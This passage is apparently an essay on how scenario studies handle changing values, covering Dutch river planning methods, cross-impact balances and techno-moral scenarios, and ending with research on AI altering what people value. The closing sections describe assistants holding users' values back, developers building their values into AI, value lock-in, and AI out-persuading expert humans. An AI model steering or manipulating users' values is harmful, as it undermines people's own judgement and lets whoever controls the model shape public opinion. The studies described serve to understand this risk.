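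One could object that no value is completely new. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz describes ten basic values that he considers universal, with only their relative importance able to change. Sustainability would then be a new application of an old concern for other people and nature. The philosopher John Danaher similarly suggests that future value systems will draw on a fixed set of goods, such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship and health. Hopster replies that sustainability doesn't seem to reduce to any of the goods on Danaher's list.

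It hardly matters to scenario builders who is right. Even if the planners of 1960 had known that people care about nature, that knowledge would not have led them to include carbon dioxide in their calculations. A model needs measurable goals, and these come from particular problems that people have already noticed.

The same gap appears when an old value becomes relevant to a new subject. People valued health long before anyone built wind turbines, but a wind-energy scenario that reports only electricity and emissions leaves out turbine noise, which Van Der Weij and colleagues point out can harm people living nearby. Researchers could reduce this risk by asking how each value on a list of familiar ones might apply, but that list wouldn't include new values.

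Value change does have early signs. Van de Poel and Kudina describe how a new value can start with a troubling situation that people's existing values don't help them resolve. They find a local answer, others with similar problems adopt it, and eventually it becomes a general standard. The term "sustainability" goes back to 1713, when Germans were worried about replenishing their forests, but sustainability took more than 250 years to become a worldwide concern.

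It is doubtful that text analysis could have alerted the planners to sustainability in the 1970s, well before the word became common, because De Wildt and colleagues chose their anchor words knowing what sustainability would come to mean. They suggest that a topic model without anchor words could detect unexpected values if enough people were writing about them, but someone would still have to recognise that a group of words about forests, oil and pesticides reflected an emerging value. A fixed set of scenarios lacks the terms for a new value, and the people who build it usually can't know what is missing.

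### A value keeps its name but changes its meaning

Google introduced Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera and an internet connection, in 2013 and promised wearers control over their own data. People near them complained that they couldn't tell whether someone wearing the glasses on a date or in a gym locker room was filming them. Google and the people who complained both used the word "privacy" for these different concerns. Van Der Weij and colleagues add that the glasses made some people uncomfortable at the dinner table even when they weren't recording.

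If a scenario study had measured privacy by how much control users have over their data, Glass might have scored high. A reader who thinks of privacy as not being watched would misread that score. This makes a changed meaning harder to deal with than a new value. Someone who looks for sustainability in a set of scenarios from 1960 can see that it is missing, but someone who finds a familiar word with a score beside it has no reason to check what the word meant.

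Researchers can limit the damage by publishing exactly what they measured, as the WRR did with nitrogen. They can also list the different meanings of a value separately. De Wildt and colleagues traced eight kinds of privacy in the literature, including privacy of the body, of personal space and of communication. Privacy of communication received more and more attention, but the other kinds didn't disappear. A study that had listed them separately from the start could have adjusted their weights without adding new terms.

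That works only for meanings somebody already knows. The AI example measures human control by whether people could still reverse the main changes. By 2045, people may use "human control" to mean that a human being must listen to their complaint. The eight futures would then contain no information about control in that sense. A fixed set fails here too, and its readers may not notice because the word still appears in the table.

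### One person wants different things in different situations

In a well-known experiment published in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the risky bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average. Participants first chose between the bets in each pair and later named a price for each bet separately. Of the 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one.

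A common explanation is that people look mainly at the chance of winning when they choose, but start from the size of the prize when they name a price. Economists doubted the result, but David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain it away in 1979 and found it again. The participants' values hadn't changed between the two questions. If the same thing happens with public goods, a survey that asks people to rank jobs and nature may assign the same people to different positions than a survey that asks how much they would pay for each.

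The philosopher Mark Sagoff describes a conflict with better reasons behind it. He asked his students about Disney's plan for a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few wanted to visit the valley in its natural state, and many would have enjoyed the resort, but nearly all thought the government was wrong to allow it. Sagoff concludes that people choose differently when they think as consumers about what they would enjoy than when they think as citizens about what their community should do.

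Privacy raises a similar conflict. The conference report *Changing Values, Changing Technologies* mentions a talk by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum about the "privacy paradox", the contradiction between what people say about the importance of privacy and how they behave. The glossary entry *value change* from IPBES, the intergovernmental biodiversity panel, counts a new order of priorities "in particular contexts" as a change of values. It seems clearer to call it a change of preference, since Sagoff's students could hold both views on the same afternoon.

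Normative scenarios mostly record what people want as citizens, but to project a scenario's outcomes, researchers also need to know what people do as consumers. Someone may sincerely vote for fewer flights and still book one. If many people do this, energy use in a frugal scenario such as the WRR's Preserving will fall more slowly than the researchers assume.

A set with a single ranking for each position can't represent this. But the problem is easier to fix than that of a new value, because the preferences already exist and researchers can ask about them. They could write a separate ranking for each context, or describe separately what a position's supporters vote for and what they buy. The bets are harder to represent, because if someone's order of preference depends on the wording of the question, there may be no stable ranking. Researchers can then only ask the question both ways and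 report the difference.

### Is a fixed set meant to represent everyone?

People who build fixed sets of scenarios can answer that they never meant the sets to represent everyone. The WRR made this point when it called its perspectives ideal types. A reader learns more from four sharply different futures than from forty that differ slightly. Researchers can also build a new set when values change. Dutch agencies published new national scenarios in 2006, 2015 and 2023.

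This is a good defence for decisions that people can revise. A ministry that reviews its farm subsidies every seven years can use a new set of scenarios each time. Rebuilding the set also deals with new values and new meanings, which rearranging the old scenarios cannot do. However, if the goals differ between sets, nobody can compare the results of 2023 with those of 2006. Researchers could avoid this by calculating results for the old goals alongside the new ones for at least one more round.

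A fixed schedule is probably a poor way to decide when to build a new set of scenarios. Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend monitoring values throughout a technology's life, for example with large international surveys or with a program that regularly searches texts for values. Scenario researchers could do the same and rebuild the set when they find a concern that none of their goals covers. Others try to include the change in the scenario itself, as de Wildt and Schweizer (2022) do for digital voice assistants in *Exploring value change*.

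The defence is weaker for decisions that outlast the set of scenarios, such as building a power station. The contrast between positions can still be useful for these decisions if the people deciding don't just pick their favourite. Van Der Weij and colleagues propose aiming for "value robustness" by choosing the design that scores best on average over several sets of values. In the harbour example, three groups might give jobs weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Keeping the shipyard then scores 9, 5 and 1, an average of 5. Closing it also averages 5, while moving it scores 7 for every group.

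That result depends on which groups the researchers included. If all three had given jobs a weight of at least 0.8, keeping the shipyard would have won. The average also treats the groups as equally important, but it doesn't settle whether today's residents or those of 2060 should count for more. The calculation also can't account for values that none of the three groups holds yet.

For such values, the council would do better to make choices it can change later. Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend designs that people can alter or use in different ways, and a lease can be flexible too. The Dutch have produced a new set of scenarios about every eight years. At that pace, if the council signs a forty-year lease in 2035 without a break clause, four newer sets will appear before the lease ends, and the council won't be able to act on any of them.

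## Which methods let values change inside a scenario?

A town council that replaces its scenarios only after values have changed may already have signed a lease it now regrets. Some researchers therefore include changes in values within the scenario, so that a council can see how they would affect a decision before making it. Much of this work comes from Dutch river management, because Dutch views on water have changed at least twice since 1900.

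### A society that changes its mind about water

In 1953 a flood killed 1,830 people in the Netherlands, and the Dutch responded by building the Delta Works, a huge system of flood defences. Within five decades they were giving their rivers more space. Offermans's *The Perspectives Method* explains that from the 1960s people lost faith in controlling nature and wanted fewer dikes. Protests eventually forced the government to change its approach.

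The Perspectives method, which Offermans developed with Haasnoot, Valkering and others between about 2008 and 2012, is meant to measure shifts in values. It uses the three types from TARGETS plus the fatalist, but treats each person as a mixture of types.

The main tool is a "perspectives map", a table with one statement from each type on each of 15 issues. On flood damage, for instance, the hierarchist wants the government to prevent it or pay for it. The egalitarian wants everyone to share the cost, the individualist thinks people who live in risky places should insure themselves, and the fatalist would rather not think about it.

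A respondent marks every statement she agrees with, whether that is all four on an issue or none. Each mark gives one point to the matching type. If she marks ten hierarchist statements, six egalitarian ones and four individualist ones, she is 50% hierarchist, 30% egalitarian and 20% individualist. The researchers plot her as a point in a triangle with a pure type at each corner. They leave the fatalist out of the drawing, since a fourth corner would need a third dimension. They can score a policy document the same way and see how far its position is from those of the people who have to support it.

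The researchers call the perspective with the most support "dominant" and the rival ones "undercurrents". People move away from their perspective when events contradict what it led them to expect. A failed dike surprises a hierarchist, for example, while thirty years without a flood may surprise an egalitarian who expected the climate to change fast. One surprise is rarely enough, but several in a row can shift the dominant perspective or allow an undercurrent to replace it. As people move away from the perspective behind a policy, the policy loses support even if it works as well as before.

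The history of Dutch rivers fits this account fairly well. According to Offermans, a mainly hierarchist and individualist society became more egalitarian from the 1960s and more hierarchist again after the Meuse flooded in 1993. *Exploring pathways for sustainable water management in river deltas* (Haasnoot, Middelkoop and colleagues, 2012) lists events that contributed to the egalitarian turn. In 1969 the insecticide endosulfan poisoned the Rhine, and in 1986 a fire at a Sandoz chemical plant killed fish over 100 kilometres. The list also includes the Chernobyl disaster and books such as *Silent Spring*, which had nothing to do with Dutch rivers. The researchers chose these events knowing which way opinion had moved, so the list explains the change but doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it.

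The team also held four workshops over a year, in which fifteen experts discussed how people's views on the Meuse in the province of Limburg would change. The experts read two possible futures for the region, with invented newspaper headlines about droughts and disasters. In one future, the researchers expected repeated droughts to weaken both hierarchist and individualist views, because neither the government nor the market had secured enough water. The participants thought the droughts could strengthen either view, since people might demand that the government take control of the supply, or might pump as much as possible for themselves. Because the same event can push a society in opposite directions, a scenario writer has to choose one or write both.

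The experts found it hard to say what they would want if there were no constraints, and kept returning to what was currently possible. Most of them also held similar views. A group like this probably underestimates how much a society can change.

The method is easier to apply to the present. Offermans compared the 2008 report of the Delta Committee, which advised the government on flood protection, with Dutch water professionals' answers to a questionnaire. The report was clearly more hierarchist than the professionals, mostly because of disagreements about drought, water supply and the place of water in spatial planning. She expects such a gap to reduce support for a policy, but she hadn't surveyed the public, whose protests had mattered most in the past.

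### When does a flood measure expire?

If support for a strategy can disappear, planners need to know when they might have to change it. In *A method to explore social response for water management strategies*, Offermans, Haasnoot and Valkering want strategies that meet their targets, cope with uncertainty and are easy to adapt. Planners can use adaptation pathways to plan these changes.

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes how to build such a plan. Planners first set objectives, such as a maximum amount of flood damage. For each possible measure, they estimate the conditions under which it would no longer meet the objectives, called its adaptation tipping point. The date when those conditions arrive is the measure's sell-by date, which comes sooner in some scenarios than in others. The planners then work out which measures could follow and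 draw the sequences as a metro-style map, with terminals where a measure fails and transfer stations where they can switch to another. They also choose signposts to monitor and triggers, the readings at which they should act.

A tipping point depends on both the river's behaviour and what people accept, so a change in values alone can trigger a switch. For example, a dike might still allow an average of €50 million of flood damage a year (this figure is invented, but the limits below are from the 2012 study). A hierarchist society accepts €2.5 billion of damage in total, so the dike lasts 50 years. An individualist society accepts only €1.25 billion and needs better protection after 25 years. An egalitarian society minds floods less and accepts €5 billion, so it can wait 100 years.

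If the hierarchist society turns individualist in year 30, the floods will already have caused €1.5 billion of damage, more than the new limit of €1.25 billion. The dike therefore expires immediately, although neither the river nor the climate has changed.

Haasnoot and colleagues tested this on the Waas, an imaginary stretch of river based on the Waal. They took three climate scenarios, generated ten different hundred-year weather series for each, and simulated 13 measures with a simple computer model. For flood protection, the choice of perspective changed the sell-by dates more than the choice of climate scenario did. For shipping at low water, the choice of perspective made almost no difference. Small ships could use the river for the whole century in every run, while the present large ships soon missed the targets under every perspective.

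The flood result depends heavily on the limits. The researchers halved and doubled the hierarchist figure, and if they had changed it by only a tenth, the climate might have mattered more. They also kept each limit fixed throughout a run, so the published dates compare three societies with different values rather than follow one society as its values change. They present the case as hypothetical and say that planners would have to validate the model before using it on a real river.

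Some of the findings would still be useful to a planner who doesn't know how values will change. Giving the river more room suits hierarchists because it lowers the flood risk and egalitarians because it helps nature. But it needs land, and it won't be possible if the town builds there first. The researchers therefore advise doing it early or at least keeping the space free. Individualists prefer floating houses and houses on mounds, but these measures don't meet the limit individualists themselves set on damage.

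Signposts could cover values too. Participants in the Meuse workshops thought monitoring opinion would be one of the main uses of the perspectives map. Choosing a trigger is difficult, though, because survey answers fluctuate. Haasnoot and colleagues point out that even peak river flows vary too much from year to year to be a good signal of climate change.

Researchers can also let people supply the reactions. In *A perspective-based simulation game to explore future pathways*, players act as water managers while a climate scenario unfolds. They choose measures and can change their coalition's perspective or join another coalition. When Haasnoot and colleagues used their own model with groups, the players mostly responded to floods and droughts after they had happened and did little to prepare for climate change. That sounds realistic, though a simulated flood gives players less reason to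 rethink their values than a real flood gives people whose homes are damaged.

### Following the argument that a technology starts

In the river methods, people can only move between types that the researchers already know. Techno-moral scenarios allow more kinds of change. Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding proposed them in *Anticipating the interaction between technology and morality* (2010). Most studies of new technology covered its effects on health, safety and the environment but treated morality as fixed, and the method was meant to address this. They applied it to biomedical nanotechnology, which works with extremely small materials and devices, and to the rules for experiments on human beings.

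The writer of such a scenario starts with today's moral rules and the disputes behind them. She then introduces a new technology and works out which rules it would unsettle. Next, she writes the arguments people would have about it, and finally she judges how they would settle the matter for the time being. The following invented example has the same subject as theirs.

At present, a patient is either receiving treatment or taking part in an experiment, and doctors need her informed consent for the experiment. This rule exists partly because doctors once experimented on people without their consent. In the scenario, hospitals begin to use tiny sensors that monitor the body from inside day and night. Every treatment then produces research data, so it becomes unclear when an experiment begins.

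The scenario's author can write the argument with the help of NEST-ethics (for "new and emerging science and technology"), a tool that Swierstra developed with Arie Rip. It is based on the observation that disputes about new technologies follow familiar patterns. Supporters promise faster cures, and critics doubt that the cures will come or ask what they will cost. Some say that patients have a right to refuse, and others reply that future patients have a right to better medicine. People also argue about who bears the risks and who gets the benefits, and about whether a life under constant measurement is a good one. Each argument tends to provoke a known reply, which gives the author some guidance on what comes next.

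She might decide that hospitals will ask for consent once, at registration, and that after twenty years most people will regard sharing their data as an ordinary duty of patients. Refusing, which seems careful today, would then seem selfish. This settlement is provisional, since people who already accept the duty will start a new argument when the next technology arrives.

This method can therefore produce a norm that nobody held at the start and show how people came to accept it. It can also show how the meaning of a word such as "consent" changes. But the author decides who wins the argument, and another author could just as plausibly have patients vote to remove the sensors. Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding offered a single example scenario, which can't show how often authors would agree. De Wildt and Schweizer point out that scenarios may miss some of the ways values change, and that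 a few storylines cover only a small part of the possibilities.

### Scoring what pushes on what

De Wildt and Schweizer use cross-impact balances, a method that searches through all the combinations of a limited list of developments. The researchers choose descriptors, the factors that matter, and give each two or more possible states. A scenario consists of one state for each descriptor. The researchers then score how strongly each state promotes or hinders each state of the other descriptors, from −3 (strongly hinders) to 3 (strongly promotes). They score only direct influences, to avoid counting the same effect twice.

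The harbour town can serve as an example with two descriptors. One is what most residents put first, jobs or nature, and the other is whether the shipyard is open or closed. An open shipyard employs people who then care about jobs, while a closed one leaves a beach that people come to love. Each row of the table contains the influence of one state on the others (the scores are invented):

| | Jobs first | Nature first | Shipyard open | Shipyard closed |
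|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jobs first** | | | 3 | −3 |
| **Nature first** | | | −2 | 2 |
| **Shipyard open** | 2 | −2 | | |
| **Shipyard closed** | −1 | 1 | | |

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed this version of the method and its consistency test. For each possible state of a descriptor, the researcher adds up the scores that state receives from the rest of the scenario. The scenario passes if every descriptor is in the state with the highest total, or in one tied for highest.

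The scenario "jobs first, shipyard open" passes. The open shipyard gives 2 to jobs and −2 to nature, so residents keep putting jobs first. Putting jobs first gives 3 to an open shipyard and −3 to a closed one, so the shipyard stays open. "Nature first, shipyard closed" also passes: the closed shipyard gives 1 to nature and −1 to jobs, and putting nature first gives 2 to a closed shipyard and −2 to an open one. The other two combinations fail. If residents put jobs first while the shipyard is closed, the closure pushes them towards nature, and they push the council to reopen it. The town has two stable futures, and its values differ between them because of what it did with the shipyard.

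Each additional descriptor adds its own scores to the totals. If a tourist boom gave 3 to nature and −3 to jobs while the shipyard was open, nature would total −2 + 3 = 1 and jobs would total 2 − 3 = −1. Residents would then put nature first despite the shipyard.

The result changes if people care most about what they are missing. An open shipyard pollutes the water, which makes nature more important to them, while a closed one causes unemployment, which makes jobs more important. When the signs in the two bottom rows are reversed to represent this, none of the four combinations passes. The town would alternate between opening and closing the yard. This future is possible, but the test would leave it out because only stable scenarios can pass.

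### Voice assistants and mosquitoes

De Wildt and Schweizer's first case is about voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, which listen all the time and may record visitors. They wanted to know whether two values would become more important: privacy and "sociality", meaning how responsible owners feel for telling their guests about the device. They chose ten descriptors with the help of one expert, an assistant professor of ethics at Delft University of Technology. The descriptors included social etiquette, the design of the devices and how strictly governments enforce privacy rules.

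These descriptors allow 5,184 combinations, of which 12 passed the test. They fall into two groups of six. In one, governments enforce the rules at least moderately, companies design for privacy, people accept the devices, and both values have low importance. In the other, enforcement is weak, people distrust the devices, and both values have high importance. The researchers conclude that manufacturers have more reason to help owners warn their guests if governments don't enforce the rules.

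The division depends on the researchers' choice to treat enforcement as independent in the matrix, so that public concern about privacy has no effect on what governments do. In reality, worried voters sometimes get stricter laws. If the researchers had added a positive score from high concern to strong enforcement, the second group would probably fail the test, because each of its scenarios combines high concern with weak enforcement. Some of the reasoning about etiquette is also unclear. In the article's table, people in the second group set new standards of behaviour, but in part of the explanation they cling to old habits.

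It is also debatable whether the values change at all. De Wildt and Schweizer count a value as important when many problems are associated with it. Privacy has low importance in the first group because laws and design protect it well. The people there may care about privacy as much as those in the second group but have nothing to complain about. If so, a company that weakened the protection because privacy seemed unimportant would find that they still cared.

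The second case concerns gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild species. Scientists could use one against malaria, for example by making most mosquito offspring male so that the population shrinks. Malaria killed 409,000 people in 2019, but a gene drive might disturb food chains or spread to other species. The conflict is therefore between public health and ecological stability. An expert on biotechnology, also from Delft, helped choose eight descriptors, including climate change, the preferred treatment and whether anyone has proved that gene drives are controllable.

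Thirty-six scenarios passed out of a reported 3,888 combinations. (The states that the article lists would give only 1,728, so the list may be incomplete.) None of the 36 has both values at low importance. Controlled gene drives can settle the ecological worries if warming stays below four degrees, though between two and four degrees they do so in only some scenarios. Malaria remains a problem either way. Uncontrolled gene drives can solve the health problem but leave the ecological one. The researchers conclude that the technology will probably remain contested and that investing in it will remain risky.

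Some of these scenarios have no explanation inside the model. Improved medicines and vaccines appear in one group with a shrinking mosquito population and in another with an exploding one. De Wildt and Schweizer acknowledge that nothing else in those scenarios determines whether the population shrinks or explodes. In the model, health matters less if there are fewer mosquitoes, which is unsurprising.

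One advantage of the method is that people can use it without programming or agreeing on a precise definition of a value. Two people may disagree about whether a host should only mention the voice assistant or also offer to change its settings, and still agree that privacy problems make the matter more pressing. The scores also make every assumption visible, so a reader can find the missing link between voters and enforcement.

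But the descriptors stay the same from start to finish, so no new value can appear. The model also describes an average person. It leaves out how groups disagree and influence each other, the process by which an undercurrent becomes dominant in the Perspectives method.

### Two hundred years of rising sea

Wedin and Wikman–Svahn (2021), in *A Value Sensitive Scenario Planning Method for Adaptation*, combined scenarios with a discussion of values but decided not to let the values change. They wanted to help planners in southern Sweden think about a sea that will keep rising for centuries. Between October 2018 and June 2020, they held five workshops with people from six coastal municipalities and various regional and national bodies.

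The participants first agreed to ask what would matter most to a Swedish coastal municipality in managing the rising sea over 200 years. They brainstormed answers, which the researchers arranged in a grid of eleven factors, such as the speed of the rise, state grants and economic inequality. The group built five scenarios by picking one outcome for each factor. In these scenarios, the sea rises by 1 to 10 metres by 2200. In the last two workshops, the participants listed the values at stake, discussed how each scenario would affect them, and considered which measures would protect them best.

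Their list has 27 entries, from democracy and natural beauty to water and sewerage. They expected economic values to take priority over environmental ones, especially if money became scarce, and thought correcting this might bring justice into conflict with individual freedom. They also feared that a slow rise in sea level would tempt municipalities to postpone decisions. For the scenarios with the highest seas, they doubted walls would be enough and saw no way to avoid moving people inland.

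Wedin and Wikman-Svahn left values out of the scenarios because they wanted to see how the sea, politics and the economy would affect today's values. They call this a simplification and argue that basic values may not change much, since people will presumably still prefer happiness to suffering. That is likely, but the choice between building a wall and retreating depends on entries such as tourism, rural culture and sense of place, which could easily mean something else in 2200.

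The separation wasn't complete either. In one scenario, the pandemics of the 2020s unite the world in the belief that human rights should come first, and countries redistribute wealth. In another, the sea rises by the same amount, but inequality grows and the municipality gets no help. The two scenarios differ partly because the people in them want different things, but the participants judged both by the values of 2020.

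In the researchers' survey, participants said they liked having a structured way to discuss the distant future. Some began to question the cost-benefit analyses that usually guide Swedish policy, because these leave out many of the values on the list. One said the scenarios felt far from reality but were still useful, since nobody knows what will happen even within their own lifetime. Another thought a real decision would need much more time.

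The researchers recruited the participants through their own contacts, so the list may lack values that other residents would have named. The method also has no procedure for handling conflicts between values. But researchers could easily extend it by having half the participants judge a scenario by the present list, and the other half by a list that people in that scenario might write.

### The methods side by side

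| Method | What drives the change | Can a new value appear? | What someone must guess | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspectives method | Events that contradict expectations | No, only new mixtures of four types | Which way an event pushes people | It fits Dutch history, in hindsight |
| Adaptation pathways | Changes in the river or in what people accept | Only if planners add a new target | How much damage a future society would accept | One imaginary river, using relations from validated river models |
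| Techno-moral scenarios | Arguments about a new technology | Yes | Who wins the argument | One example scenario, no test against events |
| Cross-impact balances | Developments that reinforce each other | No | Every score in the matrix | Two illustrations with one expert each |
| Swedish workshops | Nothing, values stay fixed | No | That today's values will still matter | The participants' opinions |

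The methods would work better in combination. Researchers could take a new value from a techno-moral scenario and add it to a cross-impact matrix as a descriptor or to a set of pathways as a target. Wedin and Wikman-Svahn similarly suggest that their discussions of values could complement adaptation pathways.

### Is this one more layer of guesswork?

A sceptic could say that scenarios already contain enough guesses about the climate, technology and the economy. River flows obey physics, and the Dutch have measured them for a long time, but nobody has equations for what people will care about. Letting values change also multiplies the number of cases to examine. Haasnoot and colleagues had 30 weather series. If a society can start with any of three perspectives and change at most once, at one of four dates, there are 27 possible histories of its values. Combining each history with each weather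 series gives 810 cases.

The usual answer, that keeping values fixed is also a guess, doesn't make a guess about how they will change any better. A planner in 1955 who assumed that the Dutch would always want higher dikes would have been wrong within about fifteen years. But a planner in 1985 who extended the egalitarian trend would have missed the return to control after 1993, and could have done better by assuming no change.

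Researchers can avoid much of the problem by varying values without predicting them. In the Waas, small ships meet the targets for a century whatever people want, so the planner doesn't have to predict their values. But the best flood measure depends on what people will accept, so she should keep her options open on flood protection. She needs to know which changes in values would alter her decision, but not how likely they are.

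This defence doesn't cover de Wildt and Schweizer's explanation of why privacy becomes more important, because that explanation is itself the result and is only as good as the scores behind it. Changing a few doubtful scores and running the test again would show whether the explanation holds. The researchers want to try the method with several groups whose opinions conflict. If experts who disagree about the scores still arrive at the same two groups of scenarios, the finding deserves more trust.

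Stronger evidence will take a long time to get. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues cite a 1993 argument that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, unless a competing plan runs alongside it. Testing a method on past events is quicker, but Dutch experts who are given the documents from 1960 already know what happened next. A fairer test might be to give them the history of a river in another country up to a certain year and ask what the people there did next.

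## What if AI itself changes what people value?

In the AI example, supporters of fair shares put work first, and in the fast world they largely fail to protect it. Suppose that most people there talk every day to an AI assistant that is good at helping them enjoy life without a job. By 2050, few of them still put work first, and they tell pollsters that things turned out well. But AI took the jobs and also helped convince people that jobs matter less, so their approval is weaker evidence of success than it looks.

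The methods described so far all judge a technology by positions that exist independently of it. If AI changes those positions, it helps set the standard by which people judge it. Floods also changed what the Dutch wanted, but nobody owned the floods or chose how they would affect people's values, whereas a company can choose what its assistant recommends to millions of users.

Clarke and Whittlestone raised the long-term concern before ChatGPT existed, in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022). They argue that competition has shaped history more than anyone's values have. Japan's rulers largely did without firearms for over 200 years, but took them up again after 1853 to keep Western powers out. AI might give people more control over the future, perhaps by helping them cooperate or by questioning their moral reasoning as Socrates did. It might also give self-interested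 groups powerful tools of persuasion. In the worst case, a group builds its own values into the AI systems that run society. Because such systems can reliably pursue the same goals for a very long time, those values would become very hard to revise, a state known as value lock-in.

### A model of assistants that hold people back

A narrower worry is that a loyal AI assistant could keep people attached to values they would otherwise have outgrown. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) built a mathematical model of this at Google DeepMind in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. They simulated users and did not measure real ones.

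Each simulated user has an assistant, and three sets of numbers describe the pair:

- *V* is what the user values now.
- *M* is the assistant's record of what she values.
- *E* is the set of values that would serve her best under present conditions.

In its simplest form, the model updates the first two at every step:

new *V* = *V* + α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

new *M* = *M* + λ(*V* − *M*)

The assistant pulls the user towards its record of her with strength α, while her own experience pulls her towards *E* with strength *w*. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but in practice it measures the assistant's influence. The assistant also corrects a fraction λ of the error in its record. The full model adds small random changes and a pull towards the user's neighbours. By default, it has 1,000 users and 60 dimensions of value, with α and λ set to 0.1 and *w* to 0.05.

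Suppose a long drought makes saving water more useful, so that *E* jumps from 0 to 1 while a user's values and her assistant's record of them are both still at 0. In the first step, her values move to 0.05. In the second, the assistant pulls them back slightly because its record is still at 0, so they reach 0.0925 instead of the 0.0975 they would have reached without it, and these small losses add up over time.

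### How far do people fall behind?

If conditions change at a steady rate, the user ends up following them at a constant distance. Tomašev and colleagues derive this distance, which amounts to (α + λ) / (λ*w*) steps. They don't publish the figures below, but these follow from the two equations with *w* at 0.05:

| Assistant | α | λ | Steps behind a steady change | Share of a sudden change still to make after 120 steps |
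|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 20 | Under 1% |
| Weak influence, slow updates | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 6% |
| Strong influence, slow updates | 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 37% |
| Strong influence, fast updates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 5% |
| Weak influence, no updates | 0.1 | 0 | Grows without limit | 67%, permanently |

The last row represents an assistant aligned to a fixed snapshot of its user's values. Many companies come close to this when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers, because the ratings stay the same until they retrain it. An assistant that keeps learning about its user does much less harm, even if its influence is strong.

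Tomašev and colleagues prove that, for one user and a steady change, more influence by the assistant always increases the total error. They also show that the assistant's record stays 1/λ steps behind the user no matter how much influence it has. If λ is 0.1, a user who is 120 steps behind the world finds her assistant only 10 steps behind her, the same gap she would see if its influence were weak, so she has no reason to distrust it. They call this a "trust trap".

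The results for sudden changes come mainly from simulation. In one run of 150 steps, the best values jump by 1.5 units at step 30. A population with α at 0.1 recovers quickly, while one with α at 0.5 stays far from the new optimum and its members keep using their assistants heavily. In another set of runs, recovery times rise sharply where α is above 0.25 and λ is below 0.1, so the risk of lock-in is highest with this combination.

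"Lock-in" overstates most of these results. If the run used the default settings, the strongly influenced population still had about 37% of the way to go when the simulation stopped, but it was moving. A proof in an appendix shows that in the basic model the effects of any single shock eventually fade. The researchers found a long delay there, and only the assistant that never updates holds people back permanently.

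The proposed remedy is an assistant whose influence falls when its user is far from *E* and recovers once she has caught up. In the simulation, this worked better if the assistant also updated its record faster during the change. Otherwise, the assistant pulled her back toward the old record as soon as its influence returned.

Two extensions of the model matter for scenarios. In one, laws and institutions follow public opinion, so when people change slowly, the conditions they are adapting to also change more slowly. If institutions respond to people as strongly as people respond to conditions, society changes at only a fraction of the pace that outside pressures alone would produce: half without assistants, a third with the default assistants, and a seventh with α at 0.5.

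The other extension adds a fixed set of values chosen by the developer. If these influence the assistant's record as strongly as the user does, then with the default settings the user's values end up halfway between those that suit her conditions and the developer's. The developer's influence also makes different groups more alike, even if they never talk to each other.

### What the results rest on

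The theorem about influence is close to an assumption, because in the basic model the assistant only pulls people towards their past and *E* is always right, so more influence can hardly help. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a society may also change for the worse, for example by eroding human rights, and that an assistant that preserves older values might then protect people. Their adaptive assistant would stop pulling people towards those values in that case too. It also needs a measure of *E*, and whoever supplies the measure decides which changes count as progress.

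The equation for *V* doesn't include how much anyone uses the assistant. Usage affects how well people do in the model but not how strongly the assistant influences them, so it would still fully influence somebody who had stopped using it. The population is also fixed, with no births or deaths, so the researchers limit their conclusions to periods within a generation. Nobody has measured α in real users or worked out how many days a step represents, so a regulator can't use the threshold of 0.25 to assess an actual product.

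*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a different model, in which lock-in is permanent. People learn from an AI that is also learning from them. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what she and others told it, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly. The group becomes certain of a false answer if the number of users, multiplied by the AI's trust in each user and by each user's trust in the AI, exceeds 1. With 100 users and both kinds of trust at 0.1, the product is exactly 1.

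This proof concerns questions that have a true answer, and questions of value may not have one. Qiu and colleagues also looked at real conversations with GPT models. They found that the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped after the release of some new versions but rose in other cases. The drops fit their hypothesis, but could also be explained by people using the new versions for different tasks.

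### Can AI change people's minds?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can move opinion. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and published their plans before collecting the data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

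| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 returned) | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater. Normally it sent almost 300 words within a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

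In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the human persuaders' effect nor any effect on donations was still detectable. The follow-up wasn't part of the published plan, but it covered 2,782 people from the first three experiments.

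### An opinion, a donation and a value

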